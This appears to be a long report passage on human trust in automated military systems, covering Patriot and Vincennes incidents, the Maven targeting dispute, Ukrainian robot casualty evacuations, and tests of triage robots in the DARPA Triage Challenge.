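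### Patriot crews and friendly aircraft

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. Ten days later, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

In findings published in 2004, the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss concluded that the Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software's criteria for such missiles were broad, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed. The Patriot crew believed a missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had completed their training, but it had focused on recognising generic threats rather than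 spotting false alarms. They also lacked some of the communications equipment that would have given them a wider view of the situation.

In the second case, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the Patriot system wrongly reported a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The system fired because it was in automatic mode. Unlike the person in the first case, who accepted the machine's wrong classification, the people here had delegated the decision to fire and do not seem to have realised what their order would do.

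The Defense Science Board investigated the Patriot's performance for the Pentagon and reported in 2005 that the system was largely automatic and that the Army trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited the heavy missile attacks the Patriot was designed for, but in Iraq, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties.

These figures show how a machine can seem almost infallible and still be dangerous to obey. Two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. But if the Patriots engaged nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, 18% of their targets were friendly. An operator deciding whether to fire needs to know how often an alarm is false, and the first figure is almost no help with that. Both figures are inexact, because many sorties never came near a Patriot and the second figure leaves out false alarms on which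 nobody fired. A triage monitor can have the same problem. If very few casualties in a group are bleeding internally, many of an accurate monitor's alarms may still be false.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the deaths, wrote that the Patriot had misclassified aircraft in tests before the war, but that neither the software nor the training was adequately changed in response. The developers and testers had feedback that the crews never received. The crews could not tell from the screen whether the system had classified an aircraft correctly, and the people harmed by a mistake were aboard that aircraft.

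The Patriot's nine missile engagements were successful and protected troops, so its failures do not show that it should have stayed switched off. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement, along with changes to software, displays and training. The Tornado case suggests that involvement alone would not have been enough. A person took part in that decision but could add very little with one minute and almost no independent information.

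### What the crew of the *Vincennes* misread

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship launched its missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. Recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them and had sent a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, concluded that Aegis had worked properly, and that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led people to distort what they saw without knowing it. The case is sometimes cited as one of a crew rejecting a machine's good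 advice, but the investigation supports only the narrower claim that the crew misread accurate data.

Aegis supplied numbers, which people then had to find, read and pass on by voice. It did not advise the captain to hold fire or identify the aircraft as an airliner. The captain's large screens did not show altitude, so to see that the aircraft was climbing, someone had to read its altitude on a smaller display and compare it with an earlier reading. The military code may have been a genuine signal from another aircraft at the airport, because an operator had probably left the equipment pointed there as the airliner flew on. It is therefore too simple to say that the crew ignored the computer, and the case is poor evidence of algorithm aversion.

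In a separate inquiry, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, also found that the airliner had been climbing on its normal route. It added that American warships in the area could not listen to civilian air traffic control, though doing so might have resolved the question.

Nobody in the control room could see that the spoken reports contradicted the recorded data. Investigators found the error when they examined the tapes, after the passengers had died. The crew also had a strong reason to fear hesitating, because a year earlier Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the USS *Stark*, which had not defended itself in time. Holding fire seemed to put the crew's own lives at risk, while firing by mistake would kill strangers.

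Medical displays can have a problem much like the one with altitude. A medic needs to know whether a casualty's blood pressure is falling. If the display shows only the current number, the medic has to remember the previous one, possibly for six patients at once. An official can find this weakness by watching a few tired medics use the display.

### Maven and the school at Minab

The dispute over AI-assisted targeting in the war with Iran concerns a much newer system, and far less is known about what happened. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Palantir's AI-enabled system Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran.

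The cause is still unconfirmed. Press reports citing American officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026).

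Outdated intelligence and over-reliance on AI are different explanations, although both could be true. If an old database listed the school as a military building, an analyst with a paper map could have made the same mistake. To show over-reliance, investigators would have to establish that the software proposed or endorsed the target and that a person accepted it despite having the time and information to know better, but neither has been publicly established.

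The speed of the campaign doesn't settle the question either, because the answer depends on how long the reviewers of this target had and what they could see. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but 50 teams working in parallel around the clock could have spent 72 minutes on each, and planners may have reviewed many of the targets before the war.

The strike has nevertheless changed the debate about commanders' reliance on AI. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep targeting decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Tornado case supports this concern whatever investigators find about Minab. Human approval adds protection only if the person giving it has time, some independent information and a real chance to refuse.

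An evacuation vehicle can also fail because of old data. If its map shows the former location of an aid station that moved yesterday, it may drive perfectly and deliver a dying soldier to an empty building. An operator who sees only a green line to the destination will approve the route. Showing the date of the last map update next to the destination would let the operator check how old the data is.

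For now, commanders are learning about Maven from accusations and denials. The people harmed at Minab had no way to report an error to those who used the system, and the inquiry that might do so for them has not been published. If an army handled the first death of a casualty carried by a rescue robot in the same way, units would have to decide whether to use the next robot based on conflicting rumours.

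### Uneventful use

All four systems are famous because of disasters or dramatic rescues. Inquiries and news stories don't cover the nights when a Patriot crew correctly ignored a false track or an F-16 landed without needing help. Unlike laboratory rates of automation bias, case histories can show how a failure came about, but not how often it happens or whether people without the machine would have done better.

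The lessons officers draw from automation depend on which cases they remember. An officer who studies the Patriot deaths may decide to question machines more, while one who studies the *Vincennes* may want people to pay closer attention to them. Both conclusions are reasonable, but an officer who holds either one still won't know from it what to do about a particular alarm.

The memorable events in casualty care will probably be less favourable to automation than those of Auto-GCAS. When Auto-GCAS pulls up a jet with an unconscious pilot aboard, there is an identifiable survivor and a video. The hypothetical uncrewed vehicle completes 75% of its trips and raises a casualty's chance of survival from 20% to 60%. Over 100 trips, it saves 40 more people than waiting would, but nobody can say which survivors would have died without it. Each of the 25 failed trips, however, leaves a wreck, a named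 casualty and perhaps footage from an enemy drone.

A commander who judged the vehicles by what people remembered would probably stop using them, which would mean 40 more deaths in every 100 casualties. To judge them fairly, the army would have to record uneventful trips as carefully as crashes and find out what happened to the casualties for whom no vehicle came.

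## Wartime use and demonstrations of uncrewed evacuation

Ukraine has begun to record some of the data that commanders would need to judge rescue robots fairly. Its forces log the missions of uncrewed ground vehicles (ground robots) in DELTA, a military data system. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026) gives monthly totals for supply and evacuation missions combined. These rose from 7,511 in January 2026 to 25,143 in August, and the total for the year had reached about 112,000 by early September.

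Few of these missions carried casualties. The Third Army Corps, one of the heaviest users, ran more than 18,000 robot missions in the year to June 2026 and evacuated just over 600 wounded soldiers, according to Volynskyi (2026), in *Ukraine's Third Army Corps has evacuated 600 soldiers in one year*. At one casualty per trip, about one mission in thirty was an evacuation. If the same share held for the whole country, robots would have made roughly 3,700 evacuations by early September, but the ministry's totals don't separate evacuations from deliveries or show how many missions failed. The ministry's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026) describes each mission as lives "potentially saved", although most carried ammunition, food and water.

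Still, robot evacuation has quickly become common. In the ministry's *Over 7,000 missions in January*, Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said it had been sporadic only six months earlier. The corps's commander, Andrii Biletskyi, has since written that in some sectors robots are the only way to evacuate the wounded. Asia Times describes a crewed evacuation in which a drone killed the driver of an armoured vehicle sent for one casualty, and six more soldiers were injured in later attempts to reach the same person.

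### Two casualties in one night

Ukrainska Pravda's *Two wounded Ukrainian soldiers rescued from right under Russians' noses* (2025) describes the best-documented rescue, which its reporter watched from the control room. The 1st Separate Medical Battalion, an experimental unit that recovers casualties for other brigades, had to retrieve two soldiers from a dugout near Russian positions in the Donbas. It used the Maul, a four-wheeled robot of its own design with an armoured capsule for one patient.

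The soldiers were wounded in the morning, but the robot did not leave until late evening. Planners spent the day plotting a 20-kilometre route around mines, mud, barbed wire and "waiting" drones, which sit beside roads and attack whatever moves. The battalion's commander, Asan Charukhov, assumed the Russians would see the robot and tried to make sure they saw it too late to destroy it.

An operator drove the Maul robot by remote control while navigators called out turns, waypoints and which side of the road to use. The video was poor and the controls lagged by about a quarter of a second. The Maul travels about a metre in that time at its usual 15 km/h and nearly three metres at 40 km/h, so the operator had to steer for where it was about to be. When the link dropped, the robot stopped until the connection returned. One person wrote down every step and mistake for a later review.

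As the robot drove out to the dugout, a Russian reconnaissance drone passed directly over it, and nobody could tell whether the drone's crew had noticed. Soldiers at the dugout loaded the first casualty, and the robot drove back to a crewed armoured vehicle waiting in a safer place. The capsule had a radio, partly because a frightened patient might try to climb out.

Charukhov then had to decide about the second soldier, who had worn a tourniquet since 8:30 that morning and could lose a limb or die. More Russian attack drones were reportedly in the air by then. He sent the robot again and replaced its operator, who was exhausted after three hours.

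This time the soldiers at the dugout loaded the casualty the wrong way round, with the radio at his feet. As they closed the lid, an FPV drone, a small attack drone flown by video, exploded above the robot. The soldiers were lightly injured and dived into a ditch. The operator drove the robot away at 20 to 30 km/h, because it could flip if it went too fast and another drone would catch it if it went too slowly. The casualty eventually reached the radio and reported that he was burning up from the heat in the capsule. Both casualties survived. The first lost a limb, and surgeons saved the second one's arm.

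While the robot was still on its way back, members of the battalion were arguing about whether it should have gone a second time. Charukhov answered that the road might be mined by the next day, or that "tomorrow there might be no one left to save". Approval can't settle this kind of commander's judgement in advance. He relied on knowing that the Maul had just completed this route, that a rested operator was available, and that waiting was dangerous too, rather than on the robot's general reliability. The good result doesn't prove him right, because the same decision might look reckless if the drone had arrived a few seconds earlier, while the capsule was open.

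The night also shows that uncrewed evacuation still puts people at risk. The soldiers who loaded the second casualty were injured, and on the first run a Russian drone appeared when the robot was a kilometre from the waiting medics. Any comparison of expected deaths that counts only the casualty and the crew the robot replaces will make the robot look slightly safer than it is.

### Remote control and the radio link

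Hardly any of this was autonomous. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, the Maul's driving is at level 1, where a person decides and acts. The main automatic function its crew describe in ArmyInform's *They set it on fire, but it kept going* (2025) is that the communications can switch to the strongest signal. They say three to six people operate a robot that replaces an ambulance crew of four. The robot therefore saves little or no labour, but it keeps its operators away from the front.

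RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains why more autonomy is hard to add. Finding a way across a battlefield takes a great deal of computing. Putting the computer aboard makes the robot more expensive and complicated, while a computer elsewhere depends on the same vulnerable link as a human driver. In October 2025, heavy fire cut contact with a robot on an evacuation mission for an hour and a half, according to its manufacturer's account in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian robot survives artillery, mines and FPVs to save wounded soldier*. The battalion tried controlling the Maul through a fibre-optic cable but stopped because jolts on rough ground can snap the cable.

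Operators can sometimes evacuate casualties with very little information. ArmyInform's *Evacuation of three wounded using a UGV* (2026) describes a robot that brought out three soldiers at once in fog. The fog hid the robot from Russian drones but also left its operators unable to see, so they guided it by coordinates.

Outsiders can easily mistake these remotely operated rescues for autonomous ones. Major General Cox, who commands the US Army's medical forces in the Pacific, told Stassis that Ukraine was experimenting with "autonomous evacuation". John Quinn, a medical volunteer in Ukraine, counts autonomous casualty movement as part of "the next leap" (Quinn, Elenberg and Elster, 2026, *The Future of Combat Medicine*). The rescues described here fit Quinn's view. Much of a Ukrainian soldier's trust in a rescue robot is trust in the team operating it from a screen, whom the soldier can often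 talk to on the way. An official who wants to approve a vehicle that drives itself can't assume that soldiers would trust it as much.

### How often the robots get through

Published success rates vary so widely that they can't all describe the same thing.

| Who was counting | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A robot company of the 92nd Assault Brigade, summer 2025 | Its last 60 missions | Two robots lost |
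| A deputy battalion commander of the 38th Marine Brigade, early 2026 | Robots sent to front-line positions | Four in five did not arrive |
| 1st Separate Medical Battalion, autumn 2025 | Attempts to reach one soldier | Six robots lost, success on the seventh attempt |
| The same battalion and the 53rd Brigade, January 2026 | Attempts to reach another soldier | Two robots lost, success on the eleventh attempt |
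| 1st Separate Medical Battalion, April 2026 | Successful evacuations in one day | Six |

The first figure comes from Small Wars Journal's *The Robot Medics of Ukraine's Frontline* (2025) and the second from Kyiv Independent's *In Ukraine's drone-dominated battlefield, critically wounded face slim chance to survive*. Both may be accurate. A robot that turns back or gets stuck has failed but isn't necessarily lost, and the 60 missions may have included easy supply runs. Sixty missions is also a small sample, and two losses are consistent with a true loss rate anywhere from under 1% to about 11%. Khomenko's *Ukraine Pulls Off Six Drone-Led Evacuations in 24 Hours on the Frontline* took its count of six successes in a day from the battalion's own announcement, and a success rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts.

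Conditions had also changed between the first two figures. The chief medical officer of the Khartiia Brigade told the Kyiv Independent that robots used to move smoothly through his sector, until Russian drones began targeting them intensely. In August 2026, Euromaidan Press' *Four ground robots for one evacuation* reported a rescue that needed four robots. A completion rate measured in one season may be badly out of date by the next, which is a problem for a policy maker whose approval is meant to last for years.

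A robot's effect on survival depends on where it fails as well as how often. The invented casualty in the comparison of expected deaths has a 20% chance of surviving if everyone waits and an 80% chance once delivered. If a robot completes one trip in five and every failure happens on the way out, the casualty goes on waiting after a failure, and sending the robot raises the chance of survival to 32%. The chance falls to 16% if every failure instead happens on the way back and kills the casualty. The marine officer was describing robots that failed on the way out. The published figures don't show how often robots fail with a patient aboard.

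A robot that fails on the way to a casualty mainly costs money, and the unit can try again. The robot that rescued the first soldier in the table cost between $24,000 and $36,000, according to *Ground drone evacuates wounded soldier despite mine blast and UAV strike* (Haladei, 2025). If each attempt has a one-in-five chance and the attempts are independent, at least one of seven will succeed 79% of the time. They are unlikely to be fully independent, because both the operators and the Russians learn the route. This soldier survived for 33 days with a tourniquet on his leg, which allowed time for a seventh attempt, but someone bleeding internally may have time for only one.

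### Publicity and missing patients

The 33-day rescue became famous. Two days after Haladei's report, the President of Ukraine's *President Awarded State Honors to the Servicemen* (2025) announced medals for twelve people and promised more ground robots. Accounts of the rescue differ somewhat. The rescued soldier, Maksym, said he had been told that a bomb dropped from a drone landed nearby without hitting him, while *Robot rescue*, in the British Army's magazine Soldier, described "direct hits" on the robot. ArmyInform's *Rescuing a soldier on the 11th attempt* (2026) gives the January mission the same length and duration as the autumn one, 64 kilometres in 5 hours and 58 minutes, although it was for a different soldier from a different brigade, so somebody probably copied the figures. These discrepancies cast little doubt on whether the rescues happened, but they make such reports an unreliable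 source for officials assessing a robot's range or toughness.

Armies have reasons to publicise successes more than losses, though some failures do become public. Euromaidan Press reported in August 2026 that a drone had hit a robot sent for two badly wounded soldiers, leaving it stopped in the open with both of them exposed. But this account still ended in a rescue, which the soldiers' unit presented as proof that its commanders don't hide behind their soldiers. The news is less likely to cover a casualty who died in a dugout after every robot failed.

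Survival figures would be misleading for a related reason. Soldiers whom a robot brings out have already survived the wait. A battalion's chief medical officer told the Kyiv Independent that most of those who reach the first medical post have only light injuries, because the critically wounded often die before anyone can move them. Another medic guessed that 80% of the soldiers whom a timely evacuation might have saved had died at the front. If that guess is even roughly right, a high survival rate among soldiers evacuated by robot would be weak evidence of what robots add.

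Researchers could make a fairer comparison in Ukraine because many units there still have no robots. They could follow everyone wounded in similar units before and after the robots arrive, counting from the moment of injury and including those who were never evacuated. They would have to account for how robots are assigned, since the army may send them first to its best units or its worst sectors. DELTA already holds the mission records, but matching each mission to a patient's medical record would be harder.

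### What users and passengers say

Ukrainian officers who use the robots speak of them without much enthusiasm. The head of the Khartiia Brigade's robot department, quoted in Militarnyi's *Khartiia ground drone evacuates wounded soldier 12 km from the front line*, called robot evacuation "a last resort" for when there is no safer option, and said its reliability was still not at the highest level. One reason is their speed, which an officer quoted by LB.ua (2026) put at an average of 7 to 10 km/h at best, so a rescue can take hours while comrades and operators wait anxiously.

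These officers seem closer to calibrated trust than most of the people in the surveys and experiments. They also distinguish between models, which Lee and See would call good resolution. They learned to do this by watching machines break, which ministry officials rarely get to see. Charukhov's battalion built the Maul after testing commercial robots whose engines failed or whose tracks came off, and in another brigade's trial only five of thirteen models finished the course.

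Some of the Maul's builders have also tried it themselves. Nataliia, an engineer in the battalion, told ArmyInform that she had lain in its capsule during training. Knowing this may reassure soldiers, much as the French supervisor's parachute jumps did.

Commanders have reasons to send a robot besides saving the casualty. The battalion's chief of staff, Ihor Ivashchenko, said that soldiers fight better if they know someone will come for them. Official incentives for evacuation are weaker. Ukraine awards units electronic points for destroying Russian equipment and killing or wounding Russian soldiers, but a meeting of the supreme commander's staff noted that units got none for evacuating their own wounded.

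The passengers were frightened. In *He was trapped on the front line for a month*, a CNN article reposted by Digitpatrox, Maksym described his ride: "You can't see anything and you're going who knows where." He expected a drone or a mine to stop the robot and leave him stranded. Russian forces had already destroyed six robots sent for him, one after it had reached his position. He got into the seventh because it was his best chance, and probably his only one. He survived but lost a leg.

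Another soldier, an instructor known as Historian, rode on a vehicle without suspension. On the bumpy road his injured foot slipped off and dragged along the ground until a comrade lifted it. He called the ride "a little uncomfortable" but much better than waiting longer for an armoured vehicle. Many others have travelled on open carts, wrapped in bulletproof blankets.

Maksym's case is an example of what Mayer, Davis and Schoorman meant by cooperation with little or no trust. Such accounts are good evidence that wounded people will accept a machine when the alternative is being left behind, but they don't show whether they would choose one if a crewed ambulance were an hour away. A policy maker could reasonably conclude that soldiers' objections are unlikely to block uncrewed rescue in desperate situations, but should be slower to assume the same for routine transport.

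A human voice seems to help casualties. *Rescue of Private "Spartak"* (ArmyInform, 2026) reports that operators kept talking to a casualty through speakers in the capsule during a mission of 5 hours and 15 minutes, and that the battalion credits this with keeping patients steady. *Wild Video Shows Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Babushka With a Military Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the rescue of a 77-year-old civilian with whom the operators had no such link beforehand. They attached a piece of blanket to the robot with the message "grandma, sit down", and she did.

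### From mannequins to the first air evacuation

Aircraft could avoid the mines and mud. *Unmanned systems seen as future of battlefield casualty evacuation* (Gosselin-Malo, 2024) describes British and American tests of uncrewed evacuation with dummies. The British Army has tested casualty evacuation concepts since 2022, and in one trial a T-400 cargo drone carried a mannequin. In February 2023 the US Navy used an uncrewed boat to take a medical mannequin from a ship to the shore. A year later BAE Systems exhibited a casualty pod for its larger T-650 drone, with a dummy on a stretcher inside, but had no date for a working prototype.

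Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Defense Forces Begin Testing Drone-Based Air Evacuation* reported a test in May 2026 in which a large drone lifted a person playing a casualty. The military wanted an alternative to ground robots, which were scarce, slow and increasingly unable to reach the front. By October, the 92nd Assault Brigade had flown out a real casualty with a heavy drone, which Werner (2026), in *Ukraine Evacuates Wounded Soldier Via Giant Drone*, calls the first such evacuation from a conflict zone. The flight shows that drone evacuation is possible, but it is weak evidence of safety because one success is compatible with almost any failure rate.

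An official can learn from a mannequin trial whether the stretcher fits and the machine can lift it. Instruments in the dummy can also measure the jolts a patient would feel, which was the NATO safe-ride group's concern. The trial can't show what would happen if a patient stopped breathing or pulled out a drip.

### A Cessna without a pilot

US Africa Command plans a demonstration with much more autonomy than the Ukrainian missions had, but without a real patient. Trevithick (2026), in *Autonomous Cessna Caravan Air Ambulance To Be Tested By U.S. Military*, reported on 11 November that Merlin Labs had a $500,000 contract to fly a Cessna Grand Caravan in Morocco early in the US fiscal year that began on 1 October. After an initial order, software is to fly the aircraft to a remote collection point, where people will load a simulated patient, and then fly it back.

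| | The Maul in the Donbas | Merlin's Cessna, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Who plans the route | A planning team, over a day | Software, from an operator's order |
| Who steers | An operator, with navigators | Software |
| If the radio link fails | The robot stops and waits | The aircraft continues on its authorised plan |
| Who is aboard | A wounded soldier | A simulated patient |
| Enemy action | Mines, attack drones and jamming | None described |

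For Africa Command, the alternative to uncrewed evacuation is often a long wait. When four American soldiers died in an ambush in Niger in 2017, the only immediate air evacuation came from contractors based more than 100 miles away. An aircraft that needs no crew on standby could help in such places if it had somewhere to land and someone on the ground to load the patient.

The demonstration could give a policy maker useful evidence about autonomous flight, especially if the testers deliberately cut the link and close the planned landing site. It would need many flights, because a system that failed one flight in four would still complete ten in a row about 6% of the time. It will give no evidence about care. The cabin is to have oxygen, power and mounts for monitors, but a monitor is not much use if nobody is there to respond. Merlin suggests that a later version, based on a larger aircraft,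 could carry an attendant. *Unmanned aerial vehicles and pre-hospital emergency medicine* cites a study in which many military casualties needed no critical intervention on the way, and therefore considers such casualties possible candidates for flying alone. Someone would still have to identify these casualties correctly before take-off.

In the Pacific, Cox's command is trying something more modest, the autonomous delivery of blood and other medical supplies. Cox told Stassis that not all of Ukraine's experience applies to a war at sea, which seems right, since a robot that drives 20 kilometres to a dugout cannot cross between islands. But Ukrainian units have shown how delivery and evacuation can work together. According to Vivdych (2026), in *Blood by drone, then a monowheel and a robot*, a wounded soldier in November 2026 needed more than a litre of blood at his position before a ground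 robot could carry him 14 kilometres to safer ground.

Starting with supplies would also be a sensible way to gather evidence. If a vehicle carrying blood crashes, it harms the person waiting for the blood but doesn't kill a passenger. Each trip also adds to the record of how often that model gets through on that route. The Third Army Corps makes roughly thirty other robot trips for every evacuation, so a commander there could know a lot about a road before sending a casualty along it. The record would need some correction, because operators may drive more gently with a patient aboard and evacuations may draw more attacks. A medic told the Kyiv Independent that Russian troops listen for the word "evacuation" on the radio and send a swarm of drones when they hear it.

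## Tests of triage robots and automatic treatment

The evidence on whether a machine can tell which casualty is dying, or keep that casualty alive, comes from technical tests, nearly all of them with actors, mannequins, animals or hospital patients. A long record of supply runs can show how often a robot gets through, but not whether a machine can do either of these tasks.

### Reading a body from a distance

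A medic feels for a pulse, watches the chest, looks for blood and asks a question. A robot several metres away has to detect the same signs from light, radio waves and sound. An ordinary camera can show blood, a missing limb, or whether the eyes are open. Its video can also reveal a pulse, because each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin. A thermal camera finds warm bodies in the dark, and a microphone picks up whether the casualty can speak.

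Radar measures breathing by bouncing radio waves off the chest. If the chest moves a distance *d* towards the robot, the round trip shortens by 2*d*, which shifts the phase of the returning wave by 4π*d*/λ radians, where λ is the wavelength. At 24 GHz, a common radar frequency, the wavelength is 12.5 mm. A breath that moves the chest 5 mm shifts the phase by about 290 degrees, but a heartbeat that moves the chest 0.3 mm shifts the phase by only about 17 degrees. A robot that sways by 1 mm therefore produces a bigger signal than the heartbeat.

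Drones sway a lot, so teams usually divide the work between drones and ground robots. The University of Pennsylvania's *Autonomous Search-and-Triage Robots for the DARPA Triage Challenge* describes a system in which drones find the casualties, and ground robots then measure vital signs and look for injuries.

### Filling in what the sensors miss

Smoke, debris and clothing hide many signs of injury, so the software must work from those it can detect. In *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage*, Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2026) used a Bayesian network, which represents how the presence of one sign changes the probability of others. They had no suitable data from real casualties, so three experts in emergency medicine described the links in words and engineers converted the descriptions into probabilities. For example, the experts said a leg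 amputation "almost always" causes severe bleeding, and the engineers gave links of that strength a probability between 0.8 and 0.95.

They also gave a casualty with a head wound a 70% chance of having closed eyes. Suppose that 20 of 100 casualties have head wounds, and that 10% of the other 80 have closed eyes. Then 14 casualties have both a head wound and closed eyes, and 8 have closed eyes for some other reason. If a robot sees closed eyes but can't see the rest of the head, the chance of a head wound is 14 in 22, or 64%.

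This kind of inference can also cause false alarms. A network that infers severe bleeding from a missing leg may do so even when a tourniquet has already stopped the bleeding. The network also treats each detector's output as correct, so a false report of an amputation could produce a false report of bleeding. Rusiecki and colleagues warn that errors could spread in this way, though they did not observe it.

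A simple rule could turn the signs into a triage category by putting everyone with severe bleeding or laboured breathing in "immediate". "Expectant" is harder to assign because it depends on how many medics and how much blood for transfusion are available, which no sensor pointed at the casualty can measure.

The team tested its network in September 2024 at the first event of the DARPA Triage Challenge, a prize competition for machines that help medics after disasters and attacks. Three four-legged Spot robots and two drones looked for 20 casualties among fog, dust, debris and vehicles. The casualties were volunteers and realistic mannequins, and the robots had to report nine signs for each.

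| Sign | Correct from detectors alone (of 20) | Correct with the network (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding | 6 | 12 |
| Respiratory distress | 5 | 16 |
| Head injury | 0 | 15 |
| Torso injury | 0 | 11 |
| Leg injury | 8 | 11 |
| Arm injury | 3 | 8 |
| Eyes | 0 | 8 |
| Movement | 0 | 8 |
| Speech | 3 | 7 |
| All signs (of 180) | 25 (14%) | 96 (53%) |

The 53% reported in the abstract as "overall triage accuracy" is the share of signs the robots assessed correctly, not the share of casualties they put in the right category. Most of the improvement came from answering more often. The detectors alone gave an answer for 31% of the signs, and 46% of those answers were right. With the network, the robots answered for 95% of the signs, and 56% of those answers were right.

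The detectors never reported on heads, torsos or movement, so the network inferred all of those answers. If most of the casualties had uninjured heads, a robot could have scored well by reporting "normal" every time. Rusiecki and colleagues compared the network with random guessing, but always giving the most common answer would be a fairer baseline.

Detecting bleeding matters most because a medic can often stop it. The network was right about 12 of the 19 casualties it assessed, and a coin toss would do at least that well about 18% of the time. The paper does not report how many of the seven errors were missed bleeding, which could leave a casualty untreated, and how many were false alarms, which could send a medic unnecessarily.

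### Cadets acting wounded

*ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) presents a British-led system that combines drone video with readings from a chest strap. It is not entirely touch-free, because soldiers would have to put the strap on before they were hurt. The system is meant to provide evidence to a medic, who makes the decision.

Cadets from a school in Shropshire acted out six injuries and movements for the drone: an arm injury, a head injury, limping, walking and then collapsing, crawling, and running. The best version of the system identified them correctly 85.7% of the time. That figure measures how well it recognises acted behaviour, which is quite different from triage.

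The cadets' hearts and lungs were healthy, so the researchers used a model trained on intensive-care records to alter some of the readings. They matched the arm injury to bleeding, the collapse to cardiac arrest and the head injury to brain injury. The model used the label of the injury each cadet was acting out, so if the researchers altered the test readings in the same way, those readings could have revealed the correct label.

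The test also seems to have been tiny. The paper does not state its size, but nearly all its accuracy figures are multiples of one-seventh, as expected with seven test clips. If there were seven, altering the readings raised the system's score from five correct clips (71.4%) to six (85.7%). A score of six out of seven is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 42% to almost 100%.

Ahmad and colleagues tried several networks for analysing the video, and two reached 85.7% accuracy. One misclassified the arm injury as a collapse, which would send a medic rushing to someone who could perhaps have waited. The other misclassified the head injury as an arm injury, which could delay care for a soldier with a brain injury.

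The researchers also made heat maps of the parts of the picture that influenced each answer. For the head injury, their own network's answer was based mainly on the hand the cadet had raised to his head, a cue that would be missing in an unconscious soldier with a head wound. Ahmad and colleagues accept that ATRACT is still of limited use on a battlefield.

### Three years of the Triage Challenge

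The score tables in DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* show how unreliable the early robots were. In 2024, 11 teams made three runs each, and 13 of the 33 runs scored zero. For ten of the teams, the final score equals the average of their best two runs. Chiron, the team that used the Bayesian network, scored 71, 53 and 28, and finished fourth with 62. Rusiecki and colleagues also left out the third run, because of a hardware failure. Leaving it out is reasonable in a study of the network's reasoning, but a commander has to take hardware failures into account.

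In 2025, the teams faced two scenarios: an attack involving a C-130 transport aircraft and a night ambush. The team DART won with 728 points, but it earned 536 of them in the aircraft scenario and only 192 in the ambush, where three other teams beat it. An official choosing a robot for night work would have wanted to see the two scores separately.

The DARPA Triage Challenge finals took place in November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in Texas. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes a scenario in which a tornado had just struck an open-air market, leaving 54 casualties. Some were trapped in basements or slumped in cars, and others wandered about asking for help. RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won the $1.5 million grand prize with custom-built drones and three Spot robots.

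In the component tests, which measured one skill at a time, DART came first at finding casualties, rapid triage and assessing injuries, while RoboScout won only the test of vital signs. But RoboScout beat DART in the exercise for which DARPA awarded the grand prize, where machines worked with human medics. The results page gives no scores, so the margin may have been small. An official who had only the component results would probably have bought DART's robots.

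DARPA says the grand prize goes to the team with the "most lives saved", but the formula in its *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* measures this less directly.

| Measure | Weight |
|---|---|
| Severely injured casualties whom medics treat in time | 20% |
| Fast, accurate location by machines | 25% |
| Fast, accurate first triage by machines | 25% |
| Correct evacuation priority | 15% |
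| Right casualties on the first evacuation vehicles | 15% |
| Machines run autonomously for at least 60% of the time | 15 bonus points |

If each measure runs from 0 to 100, the autonomy bonus is worth as much as treating 75 more of every 100 severely injured casualties. In practice the trade-off would be less extreme, because a team that treated that many more people would probably score higher on the other measures too. A competition meant to advance autonomy can reasonably reward it, but the bonus does not depend on how the patients fare. The formula also compares the teams only with each other. To find out whether the robots helped, DARPA would need to score medics who worked through the same scenario without them.

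### What an accuracy figure hides

The Challenge also had a competition for algorithms that use records from trauma centres to predict which patients will need life-saving treatment. According to DARPA's *Tackling Complex Data*, teams could win a prize in 2025 only if they passed separate thresholds for sensitivity (the share of urgent patients the algorithm flags), specificity (the share of other patients it does not flag) and lead time (how early the warning comes).

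An invented example shows why this is better than a single accuracy figure. Of 100 casualties, 10 will die without quick treatment. A medic checks only the people a triage aid flags, in random order, and can treat any dying casualty the medic finds.

| Aid | Dying casualties flagged (of 10) | Others flagged (of 90) | Accuracy | Dying casualties reached, with time for everyone flagged | Dying casualties reached, with time for 12 checks |
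|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nobody | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Selective | 9 | 9 | 90% | 9 | 6 |
| Cautious | 10 | 40 | 60% | 10 | 2.4 |

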